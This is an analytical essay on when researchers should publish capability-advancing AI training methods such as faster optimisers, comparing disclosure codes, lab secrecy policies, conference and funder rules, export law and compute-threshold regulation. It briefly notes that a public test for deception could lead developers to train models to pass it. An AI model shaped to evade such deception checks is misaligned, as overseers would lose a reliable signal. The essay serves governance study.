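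Another commenter argued that interpretability helps capabilities more than safety, because capabilities are easier to improve and more people work on them. They recommended research focused narrowly on models' values, with results that would be hard to use for anything else. Someone else replied that broad research is more likely to reveal problems nobody knew to look for. They added that a workable idea may be worth far more in a field that has few than in one that has many, even if most of its readers work in the field that has many.

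The safety benefit of publishing is also uncertain. Potts, who is optimistic about interpretability, concedes that it has not yet come close to making AI safer and that most safety gains have come from testing behaviour and adjusting training. An author should therefore ask for evidence of the benefit as well as the harm.

The harm and benefit of publication can both be expressed in researchers' time. The method with a CEG of 1.4 had an expected effect of 7 days after allowing for transfer and adoption. If there is a 10 per cent chance that dangerous capability arrives before anyone rediscovers the method, publication brings that capability forward by 0.7 days on average. If 1,000 people work on safety, the field loses 700 researcher-days. Publication would make up for this if the method saved 50 of them two weeks each, which a useful method might well do.

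Now suppose that a method has a CEG of 2, an 80 per cent chance of transfer and adoption, and no prospect of rediscovery before dangerous systems arrive. The expected loss is about 75 days for each of 1,000 people, or 75,000 researcher-days. Only an extraordinary benefit to safety research would make up for that. These inputs are invented, and the calculation ignores everything except researchers' time. Someone who expects AI to bring large medical or economic benefits would also count the delay as a drawback of withholding. Even so, the two results differ by a factor of about 100, so rough estimates of the gain, the delay and the nearness of dangerous systems can be enough to distinguish an ordinary optimiser from one that calls for caution.

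## Choosing what to disclose, to whom and when

An author who decides that a method calls for caution has several options between full release and silence. The options differ in who learns about the method, how much they learn and when, and in whether the author can change course afterwards. An author who withholds a method can still publish it later but can't take it back once it is published, because copies of a deleted paper survive and anyone who remembers a simple idea can write the code again.

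### From full release to silence

Full release means publishing the code, settings and results, and telling people about them. Other researchers can then find mistakes, safety teams can use the method, and newcomers without contacts in the field can build on it. The author also gets credit, which matters for jobs and grants. But full release also gives every developer the method at the same time.

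Publishing without promotion keeps most of these benefits and reaches fewer people at first. An author might put the method in the appendix of a paper on grokking, or post it on a forum for safety researchers instead of submitting it to a conference. This works only until somebody else draws attention to the method. One analysis of grokking spread widely among academics after a social media thread about it went viral. Quiet release may also protect less than it used to, because AI agents can search public code, as one did in Prime Intellect's experiment.

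An author can also publish the findings but omit the part that speeds training. This is easiest when the findings and the tools are separate. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how public posts can influence what AI search engines cite, reports the size of the effect but withholds its templates for generating such posts. It argues for publishing the measurements because this kind of manipulation is already for sale and defenders need to know how serious it is.

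An optimiser is rarely easy to split into parts to publish and parts to withhold. Muon's update takes three lines, and a specialist could work out most of them from the phrase "orthogonalise the momentum". If an author removes the formula and reports only that a small change to Muon's momentum saves a third of the compute, specialists still learn that the change exists, roughly where to look, and how large a gain to expect. Nobody can check the claim, so the redaction makes the author less credible, and it may protect very little. Omission works better when the speed-up was only a convenience. If a paper on the causes of grokking reaches the same conclusions with ordinary AdamW runs, its author can report those and leave out the accelerator, though anyone who repeats the experiments will then need longer runs.

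Sharing a method only with vetted readers still allows some checking and some use. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes graded access for outsiders who test AI companies' models. At the lowest level, a company might only give yes-or-no answers about its internal evaluations, while at the highest it shares the full reports. For a training method, the author might start by sharing the measured gain at each model size, then add the loss curves and tuning records, and share the code only with those who need to run it. The main weakness is leakage, because a reader can reveal the idea behind an optimiser in one sentence, without anyone stealing a file. If each of 20 readers has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the method within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 per cent.

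Delaying publication protects against misuse until the release date or until someone else publishes the method, whichever comes first. It also makes safety researchers wait, and the author may lose the credit for being first.

Software security researchers also delay publication. They tell the maker of a flawed program privately and publish once there has been time to fix it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 warning by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe against adopting these norms wholesale in AI, because whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders depends on the field. With a faster optimiser there is no flaw to fix, so a delay helps only if safety work advances in the meantime.

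Withholding a method altogether gives the longest protection, but only until someone else rediscovers it. The effect also depends on whether the author uses the method. A university group that neither publishes nor uses it gives nobody an advantage, whereas a company that keeps it secret but trains its next model with it still advances capabilities, and the secrecy mainly protects the company's lead.

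### The 2023 debate over interpretability

In spring 2023, a few months after H3 appeared, interpretability researchers argued publicly about whether to keep publishing. Those who opened the debate proposed deciding case by case, weighing how much a piece of work helps alignment against how much it helps capabilities.

The case for publishing interpretability research is that alignment is probably hard enough to need many people combining partial solutions, which they can't do without reading one another's work. Publication also attracts new researchers, and authors who expect criticism check their results more carefully. But interpretability research could also advance capabilities in three ways. A finding might improve models directly, or inspire somebody else's design, as induction heads inspired H3. Better tools might also shorten developers' trial and error by showing them what a model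 has learned.

They knew of very few capability gains from interpretability at the time, but they suspected this was because the field had achieved so little. They expected its usefulness for alignment and for capabilities to grow together. There may already be more evidence of capability gains. Potts credits sustained study of attention with many fundamental improvements, although he counts informal, ad hoc analysis as interpretability.

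A few findings matter far more than all the others. An author who has published five minor results without harm has therefore learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. One smaller worry is that if a test for deception is public, developers may train their models to pass it.

They therefore advised sharing a fundamental insight that could change how people design or train networks with a small trusted group first. Authors could publish more freely if they had only a technique for detecting what a network represents, or another example of a known mechanism. A new optimiser changes training by definition, so one with a large gain would also go to the trusted group first.

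One critic thought this far too cautious. The critic argued that many people try to improve training and find it difficult, so researchers who aren't trying will seldom do it by accident. But the critic accepted that an author might hold back a result strongly suspected of advancing capabilities. That reasoning also covers an author who has measured a speed-up against a tuned baseline, since a measurement is stronger evidence than a suspicion. The two sides disagreed about interpretability in general but were much closer on results such as a faster training method.

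Another researcher doubted that anyone could sort insights in this way. On this view, aligning a network takes much the same understanding as improving it, and an author would often learn only years later which use had come first. Others thought the choice of project mattered more than the choice to publish, since an author whose result would do harm if published should usually have worked on something else. This advice is sensible at the start of a project, but it doesn't help someone who has found a speed-up by accident while studying grokking.

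Participants also disagreed about recruitment. Supporters of openness said that exciting papers draw talented people into safety research. A critic replied that the same papers draw people into designing better architectures, and that invitation-only workshops would recruit safety researchers with less spillover. One participant guessed that publication norms could change the pace of capability progress by about 10 per cent. The critic agreed that norms could matter but expected the proposed ones to do more harm than good, and neither had data to settle the question.

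### Soares's closed network

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a middle course between open publication and secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He would like researchers from many organisations to form a network in which they share findings freely and commit not to use them to push the capability frontier. Findings would still reach safety researchers outside the author's own group.

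Soares concedes that keeping research private slows it. In 2023 he also thought that interpretability was probably not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that the field needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But he expected that a field good enough to make a real difference to safety would find serious capability improvements before it had finished the job, and would have to close before then. He considered it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private. Work on a general-purpose optimiser is direct capabilities research whatever its author's motive, so his argument is stronger for optimisers than for interpretability.

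A commenter on Soares's post suggested how such a network might operate. Members would sign non-disclosure agreements, either legally binding or honour-based. The network would have central lists of trusted people and organisations, standard channels with different levels of security, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. The commenter accepted that this would slow the work but had found no less burdensome solution.

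The best objection in the same discussion came from someone who saw interpretability more as tools than as insights. Tools improve because thousands of users complain, fix small faults and add features, as happened with PyTorch. The objector would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years on, everyone could easily look inside their models. Optimisers improve in the same way. Muon became usable at large scale because other people found its faults and published fixes. But an author worried about capabilities would want to avoid that process for an optimiser, so the objection is stronger for tools that inspect models than for tools that train them.

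Another commenter worried that if only people who fear advanced AI keep their research private, the fastest progress in open research will come from people who expect alignment to happen without deliberate effort.

A network for training methods would also have trouble deciding whom to admit. Many safety researchers work for the companies that train the largest models, and the network would lose much of its value without them. Admitting them would mean trusting each one not to tell colleagues about a large compute saving, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a company's next optimiser came from the network. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". A network may therefore slow the spread of a simple method without stopping it.

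Sharing work only within a closed network could also make a small field more inward-looking. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes how safety researchers already train, find funding and publish largely outside academia. It suggests that they may be creating new problems as they solve academia's. Outsiders can at least read self-published work, but they couldn't read work kept inside a closed network.

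### Navaie's disclosure code

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) contains the most detailed procedure, a proposed code for research that claims to advance alignment. Its default is openness, but authors may restrict material that is commercially confidential or that creates an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Navaie wants to separate transparency about evidence from transparency about capabilities. He compares this to medicine, where drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesise the drug.

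The code has a ladder of four disclosure levels.

| Level | What the authors release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation procedure, overall results and a summary of uncertainties |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without prompts, weights or attack details that would add capability; the authors log their reasons |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders such as replicators, under agreed terms |
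| L3, delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now; the material once risks have fallen or protections exist |

A restriction goes through these steps:

1. The authors classify their claim. T0 covers exploratory ideas, T1 ordinary research claims, T2 claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures, and T3 claims that people will use to justify deployment or governance decisions. The demands rise with the tier. A T1 claim needs an analysis plan, full reporting of failed experiments and a package for replication, while a T2 claim also needs independent replication or adversarial testing.
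2. A committee meets. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. Companies may use their own safety team in place of the outside expert where the knowledge is proprietary, but for T2 and above they still need a named external reviewer. T3 claims require a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments.
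3. The committee completes and signs a five-part template. It states who could misuse the material, how and at what scale; how plausible and how large the harm is; whether redaction or controlled access could reduce it; which level of the ladder applies; and when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider. If a part is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction.
4. The committee publishes a log entry with the disclosure level, the kinds of material withheld, the basic reason, the review date and the members' names.
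5. Anyone may appeal. Objectors can argue that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A second committee then decides, and at least half its members must be new to the case.

Navaie acknowledges that he has not shown that the code improves research. He applied its scoring rubric to eight well-known alignment papers, and a second person independently scored three of them. The two agreed on 83 per cent of the scores, which suggests that people can use the rubric consistently but does not test the disclosure procedure. He also expects adoption to be difficult because a laboratory that follows the code alone pays for paperwork, reviews and hostile replication while its competitors don't. Small groups may struggle to afford any of it. Among other remedies, he proposes that funders set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety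 research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims.

### How the code handles a training method

The template suits a dangerous tool better than a general gain in efficiency. For a program that bypasses a chatbot's safeguards, a committee can name the likely attackers and estimate the damage. A faster optimiser may contribute to harm without anyone misusing it, so a committee that takes the question about misuse literally would find no threat and refuse any restriction.

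*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives an example of harm without a malicious user. Some proposed rules apply only to training runs above a compute threshold. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model may need less compute than the threshold, so regulators have to lower it. Eventually developers could train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations and a dangerous model takes 1.2 × 10²⁵. A method with a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 1.5 cuts this to 8 × 10²⁴, and the rule no longer covers the run, even if the developer follows every law and means no harm.

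A committee could fix the template by asking who would adopt the method and what would happen sooner as a result. It would estimate harm from the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the chance of transfer and the time to rediscovery. Under mitigation, it would ask whether the safety benefit remains without the part that speeds training.

Even with a different template, a larger gap would remain. A committee meets only when somebody wants to restrict something, so it would never review a powerful optimiser whose authors want to publish it in full. The tiers leave a similar gap because they depend on how much people will rely on the safety claim. A paper with a modest safety claim and a huge speed-up would count as T1, and the code wouldn't apply to a paper with no alignment claim. Navaie designed the procedure mainly to stop unjustified secrecy, and it does little to prevent careless publication.

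The ladder also works unevenly for optimisers. Redaction at L1 may fail because the idea is so short. Controlled access at L2 depends on a few people keeping a simple secret, and the outside expert on the committee may well work for a competitor. Other groups could also infer from a log entry reading "optimiser code withheld, efficiency risk" that something worked. L3 probably fits best because it treats the restriction as temporary.

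### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy makes it harder to discover that a claim is wrong. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its main claim. With only ten papers and one person coding them, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Even published claims may therefore go unchecked, but secrecy makes outside checking almost impossible. This is a particular problem with optimisers, whose claimed gains often shrink when someone else tunes the baseline. An author who withholds a twofold speed-up may really be withholding a 1.1-fold one, in which case safety researchers are denied the method for no benefit. It is therefore worth having one outside group check the claim privately before any long restriction.

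*On closed-door AI safety research* describes how outside researchers have to guess what large companies are doing internally. They may repeat finished work, or avoid an obvious project because they wrongly assume a company is already working on it. Worse, a company may release a model that would have been safer with a technique its competitor had kept secret.

The post calls this "safety hoarding" and suggests several commercial motives. A company may want to be known as the only safe developer or to be ready before its rivals when regulation tightens. It may also hide a safety technique that it finds too expensive to use, to avoid criticism for not using it. The post admits that the evidence for these motives is thin. A former OpenAI employee wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, but an OpenAI researcher said that most of its work on existential risk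 is published. Some work goes unpublished because writing a good paper takes weeks. The evidence is stronger for self-driving cars, where people in the industry told researchers that they treat safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

An intermediary could pass results between companies without publishing them. *On closed-door AI safety research* recommends the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for this role. A commenter on the post wanted to know more about the forum's independence first, and the author conceded that the recommendation had gone too far.

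Companies can also use safety concerns as a pretext for ordinary commercial secrecy. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that information counts as a trade secret in US law only if it is not generally known, it has economic value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. In practice, most companies simply assert trade secrecy, even when the information may not qualify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies sometimes need to protect trade secrets but notes that low transparency makes it harder for independent researchers to study their systems.

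Navaie handles information hazards and commercial confidentiality with the same ladder, which makes them hard to tell apart. A company with a faster optimiser has both reasons to hide it and will naturally cite the information hazard, because that sounds more respectable. A simple check is whether the company uses the method in its own training. If it does, the restriction protects its market position at least as much as it protects the public, and the log should record that.

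Private methods may already matter more than any single publication. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across the industry raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it studied, while developers' own techniques produced differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed to reach a given capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that such secret innovations could slow smaller developers' efforts to catch up. Someone who fears a concentration of power will want the methods to spread, while someone who fears a crowded race may prefer that they stay secret.

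### Two invented cases

Suppose a researcher has a method that speeds up grokking. On modular addition, it cuts the delay before generalisation from 40,000 steps to 2,000. In language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights, it does no better than well-tuned AdamW. The researcher wants to publish because others could use the method to study how networks move from memorising to generalising.

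Most assessors would choose L0. Suppose the method still has a 2 per cent chance of working at scale in some form, with a CEG of 1.4. At the growth rate of 15 used earlier, that gain is worth about 45 days, so the expected effect is less than one day even if every developer adopts it. The paper should include the failed language tests, which Navaie would require at T1 anyway. Reporting them saves other people from repeating the work and shows developers that the method probably isn't worth their time.

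A more cautious assessor might put the chance at 15 per cent, which gives about seven days. The language tests used each text only once, so the method might still help with repeated data. It might also turn out to be closely related to Muon, as egalitarian gradient descent did. This assessor could reasonably ask for a literature search and two weeks of tests on repeated text before release. If neither found anything, the two assessors would agree on L0.

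In the other case, a safety method makes a chatbot's refusals carry over to new languages and codes. It also has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 1.5 over the best public training recipe at every model size from 100 million to 10 billion weights. An independent group has confirmed both results.

The authors should first find out whether they can separate the method's effect on refusals from its effect on training speed. If the refusals survive without the part that speeds training, they can publish a slower version at L1. But developers in a hurry who might have adopted the safer method for its speed will then ignore it. And if the missing part is easy to guess, others will soon restore it.

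If the effects are inseparable, the authors need to know how much time is at stake. *The Closing Window* gives estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If compute also grows 5-fold a year, effective compute grows between 15-fold and 300-fold a year, and a CEG of 1.5 equals about 55 days of progress at the slower rate and 26 at the faster. The wide range of estimates changes the answer by only a factor of about two.

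The assessors' views about rediscovery matter more, and can lead them to opposite decisions even when they accept the same measurements. Suppose we use the 55 days, count 1,000 safety researchers, and assume that developers would adopt the method at once and that publication would save 400 of the researchers three weeks each, or 8,400 researcher-days in total. One assessor thinks AI agents will soon find the method anyway, and puts the chance that dangerous capability arrives before then at 10 per cent. The expected loss is 5,500 researcher-days, which is less than the saving, so publication is better. Another thinks the method rests on a new principle and that dangerous systems are close, and puts the chance at 80 per cent. The expected loss is then 44,000 researcher-days, and L3 looks better.

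Sharing the method only with selected readers (L2) is less of a compromise here than it seems. The safety teams at the largest developers could make the most use of the safety benefit, but they work beside the people best placed to exploit the faster training. An assessor who favours delay might therefore share the method only with academic groups, which would keep it out of most of the chatbots that need it.

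Assessors could also disagree about how publication would affect developers of different sizes. Gundlach and colleagues point out that methods whose gain grows with compute favour the largest developers. A constant 1.5-fold gain helps everyone in the same proportion and is small compared with the 61-fold differences that may already exist between developers. One assessor might conclude that publication would hardly change who leads, while another might reply that the leaders can add the method to everything they already have.

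If the committee chose L3, it could set a review after six months and agree to release the method at once if another group published an equivalent. It could also bar the authors from training any large model with the method in the meantime. Navaie does not include this condition, but it would show whether the restriction was really about safety.

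## Disclosure rules that organisations, conferences, funders and states apply

No author has to follow Navaie's proposed disclosure ladder. A researcher with a faster training method is more likely to face an employer's publication review, a conference's submission form, a funder's conditions and, occasionally, export law. Most of these rules barely address general training methods. Two small AI safety groups adopted rules because they feared their own research might speed up AI development, but neither has published much evidence of how well the rules worked.

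### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) gives the reasons and describes part of the new research, a search for foundations for optimisation other than gradient descent. Soares didn't expect these to beat ordinary machine learning on speed, but he wanted them to apply just as broadly and produce systems that people could understand and direct.

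Soares thought it very hard to predict whether alignment work would also advance capabilities, and gave two analogies. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of "between 4 and 9" is "between 2 and 3". It controls errors but could never make ordinary arithmetic faster, so an alignment insight of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning, so an insight of that kind might advance capabilities years later. Because MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind it had, Soares favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

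Another reason for the new policy was that staff reported shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet worked out, and thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside. Under the policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before wider release. The earlier practice was slow. MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to publish logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, although it had no practical engineering use.

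Soares expected substantial drawbacks. Recruitment, fundraising and collaboration would become harder, and outsiders would give less feedback. He still predicted a significant net gain in speed.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the main project had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He didn't list secrecy as a possible cause, and a speculative project may well fail when conducted openly too. But slow progress was one of his stated reasons for losing hope, so there is little sign of the predicted gain in speed.

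The expected trouble with fundraising did not appear at first. Donors gave MIRI about $6.4 million in 2020, most of it from one large foundation. MIRI spent about $7.4 million that year, but it called the support strong and held no formal fundraiser that winter. Smaller donors may find secrecy harder to accept. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one reader objected that nobody could judge the institute without a list of its outputs and their costs. An employee replied that people overestimate how much MIRI has withheld for fear of speeding up AI, and that it omits such lists mainly to stay free to try unusual projects. The employee's personal view was that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing.

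Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed MIRI's policy as a source of data about the consequences of keeping research private, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). The policy has produced very little such data, because outsiders can't tell whether MIRI withheld anything that developers could have used. They therefore can't say whether the policy prevented any harm.

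### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture, a London company founded to work on alignment, was far more specific about what to keep secret. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI. Its examples are all about faster training:

- code that trains networks faster;
- a new technique for doing so;
- a new theory that leads to such techniques;
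- the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique to train networks faster;
- the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one.

The last two are on the list because they draw attention to an idea. By this standard, Moonshot would have leaked a hazard just by announcing that it used Muon, even if it had kept its code and fixes private. That seems reasonable, since other developers learned from the announcement that Muon worked in a very large model and was worth trying.

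Every project has one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make the project more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Every project member and the information-hazard coordinator agree |
| Private | Stated groups, such as Conjecture and one other safety organisation | Every project member agrees, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves |
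| Public | Anyone | Nothing further, but the step is irreversible |

Conjecture's policy was that any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should begin as secret. It also restricted information inside the company, because if each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all its secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is only 21 per cent. Staff were to share secrets by word of mouth where possible, and to expect dismissal if they deliberately leaked one.

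Readers found practical weaknesses. Everyone who knows a secret must agree to release it, so the more people know it, the harder it is to release. Waiting for outside advisers could stretch a decision from days to months. Only the coordinator, who was also the chief executive, could see every project, and one reader worried that this would leave him with nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with. Critics later raised the more serious problem that staff who don't know what their colleagues are working on can't judge whether their employer is adding to the risk.

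Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reported that many people and organisations had praised the policy, but none had publicly committed to a similar one. Conjecture knew of only one that had privately adopted such a policy. Meanwhile, other developers kept releasing more capable models. The retrospective gives no count of secret projects or leaks, so it can't be used to judge how well the policy kept secrets. In 2023, critics complained that they could not assess Conjecture's new research plan because Conjecture was withholding the details.

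The list of hazards is probably the most useful part of the policy for an assessor. An author can check a planned talk or paper against it in a few minutes, and it covers hints as well as code. Secrecy by default is harder to justify for small experiments. A method that speeds up grokking but does nothing for language models would start out secret, and its author would need everyone's agreement to publish a harmless result.

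### What AI companies publish

Large developers also withhold training methods, but they use them in their own models, and their reasons are mixed. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. But when it omitted the training method from its GPT-4 technical report in 2023, it cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Outsiders cannot tell whether either reason alone would have led the company to withhold the method.

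In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish work on capabilities because it does not want to speed up progress. It has also described weighing each release's benefit to safety against the risk of acceleration, with a formal review for difficult cases. This is close to the procedure a cautious assessor would want. But Anthropic sells the models it trains, so withholding this work also protects its business.

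The evidence of a commercial motive is clearest for Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced tougher vetting, and other outlets repeated the main points. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit (extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*), a category that would include a strong new optimiser.

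Google DeepMind reportedly also held back papers that showed Google's models performing worse than others or revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). Concern about faster AI progress can't explain why a company would hide its own product's poor results. These accounts come from a handful of insiders, some of whom had left the company, but they agree on the motive.

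Google can use an embargoed method from the first day. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a start-up, objected that the new rules would stifle innovation. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* likewise describes growing secrecy across the industry as one of the things slowing AI, because ideas no longer pass as easily between companies. Someone who fears rapid progress could see that slowdown as a benefit, even though the companies did not intend it.

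Secrecy may also lead researchers to leave a company. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports that DeepMind began losing more people to rivals around the time it tightened its rules. Researchers at Zeki, which supplied the data, think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The timing is weak evidence for this, because a quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, which publishes little about how it improves its models. Many of those who went there probably had other reasons.

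Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often publish much more. Moonshot described its changes to Muon and released code, and DeepSeek explained how it trained its R1 model, including what had failed. The Allen Institute for AI goes further and releases the training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. Many open-weight developers still keep their data private. Openness can also benefit developers commercially, because outsiders improve their methods and build products on their models. These publications limit what secrecy elsewhere can achieve, since one company's embargo cannot contain a method once another company has described it publicly.

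### Conferences and funders

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist, on which authors indicate whether they discuss possible harms. Under the checklist's guidance, authors should mention a direct path to a harmful use, such as better image generators being used to make deepfakes, but they needn't mention that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could help people train deepfake generators faster.

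NeurIPS thus exempts almost exactly the kind of method that Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire is designed to flag. The exemption is understandable, because thousands of authors would otherwise write the same vague paragraph. But a researcher who doubles training speed can also complete the form honestly without considering what the speed-up would change.

ICML, another leading conference, has required an impact statement since 2024. For papers whose consequences are those of machine learning in general, which will normally include optimiser papers, authors may use a standard sentence saying they see nothing to highlight.

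The 2020 experiment at NeurIPS is the best source of evidence on such statements. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collects the statements from all that year's papers and concludes that such a requirement needs proper incentives, clear guidance and open discussion of the results. The data show what authors wrote but can't show whether anyone changed a project or withheld a method. Conference rules also apply late, when the work is finished and often already public as a preprint. Jordan released Muon without going through a conference.

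A funder can refuse to support work before it begins. The US National Science Foundation's programme on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which opened in 2023, excluded proposals that would raise safety mainly by improving standard measures of performance, such as accuracy. This excludes proposals for an optimiser whose only safety benefit is that better-trained models make fewer mistakes.

The exclusion concerns the source of the safety gain and sets no limit on the capability gain. Suppose a method makes a robot stop reliably when it meets conditions unlike its training data, and also halves the compute needed to train any network. A proposal to develop it would be eligible because the safety gain doesn't come from better standard performance. A funder worried about capability externalities would need a second condition, for example that applicants measure the method's compute-equivalent gain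 (CEG) and agree on a release plan before publishing.

### Export law

American export regulations don't cover information published without limits on further distribution. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, unless the researchers have accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. The European Union's rules on dual-use goods similarly exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. An author who posts a new optimiser openly therefore needs no export licence.

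Controlled sharing is legally more complicated than open publication. An author who sends unpublished code to a few vetted readers abroad can't claim that it is already public, and may lose the exclusion for fundamental research if a sponsor controls publication. A general training method will usually need no licence, because the control lists mostly name more specific technologies, but the author may still have to check, which they wouldn't have to do if they gave the code to everybody.

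In January 2025, the United States issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public and did not restrict published training methods. The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training techniques and give the documents to the AI Office on request. Models released under free and open licences are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. This lets regulators learn about a method without revealing it to competitors. The duty falls on companies that train models, so an academic who invents an optimiser is not covered.

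### Rules triggered by compute

Several laws apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Compute is easy to count and known early, but such rules weaken as models need less of it to reach the same capability.

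Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After 12 months, developers can train it with 10²⁶ operations, and a rule with that threshold stops covering it. If someone publishes a method with a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 1.4 and developers adopt it at once, the requirement falls immediately to 2.1 × 10²⁶. It then reaches the threshold after about eight months, nearly four months earlier than it would have without the method.

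Legislators partly anticipated the problem. The European Commission can change its compute threshold as algorithms improve, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. This works only if officials know how fast the compute needed for training is falling, and published research helps them track that. A method that a company keeps secret reduces its compute needs by just as much, but regulators may not find out.

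### Treaties and the calls to slow down

MIRI now wants states to restrict everyone's AI research. In 2023 it moved its priority from research to policy and communications. Its first objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not agree to a halt, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. One member of staff dissented in the same announcement because she expected more from technical research and safety standards over the next few years than from regulation. By the end of the next year, MIRI (2024) considered human extinction extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

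In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the compute used in training and track AI chips to enforce the limits. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without the research ban, the compute limit would have to keep falling to remain safe as training needed less compute.

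Research is much harder to police than chips. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a town, whereas Muon's inventors could test their idea on eight chips, and a grokking experiment needs only one. Inspectors would have to watch people, through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services, and could easily miss a small group. It would also be hard to decide which research to ban, because a broad ban on methods that speed up training would probably stop safety researchers from studying grokking, and a narrow one would have missed Muon, which was first tested on small photographs. MIRI's team concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

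Christiano's worry about sudden catching up also applies to the treaty. If it broke down after several years, its members would still have better chips and perhaps a stock of secret methods, and could advance very quickly. Supporters can answer that the years gained might bring better safety methods. People who think the danger is small or distant would reject the treaty because it would delay medical and economic benefits and put scientists under surveillance for little in return.

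The calls from AI companies in 2026 are milder. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needs pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump vowed never to stifle AI, according to the Associated Press. Later that month, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force.

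None of Amodei's three steps restricts the publication of training methods, but an agreement on pace would make such methods more important. If companies agreed only to limit the size of their training runs, each could still get ahead by using its compute more efficiently, and a published optimiser would let all of them move faster without breaking the agreement. If they limited the capability of their models instead, a faster optimiser would let them reach the limit with less compute but would not raise the limit.
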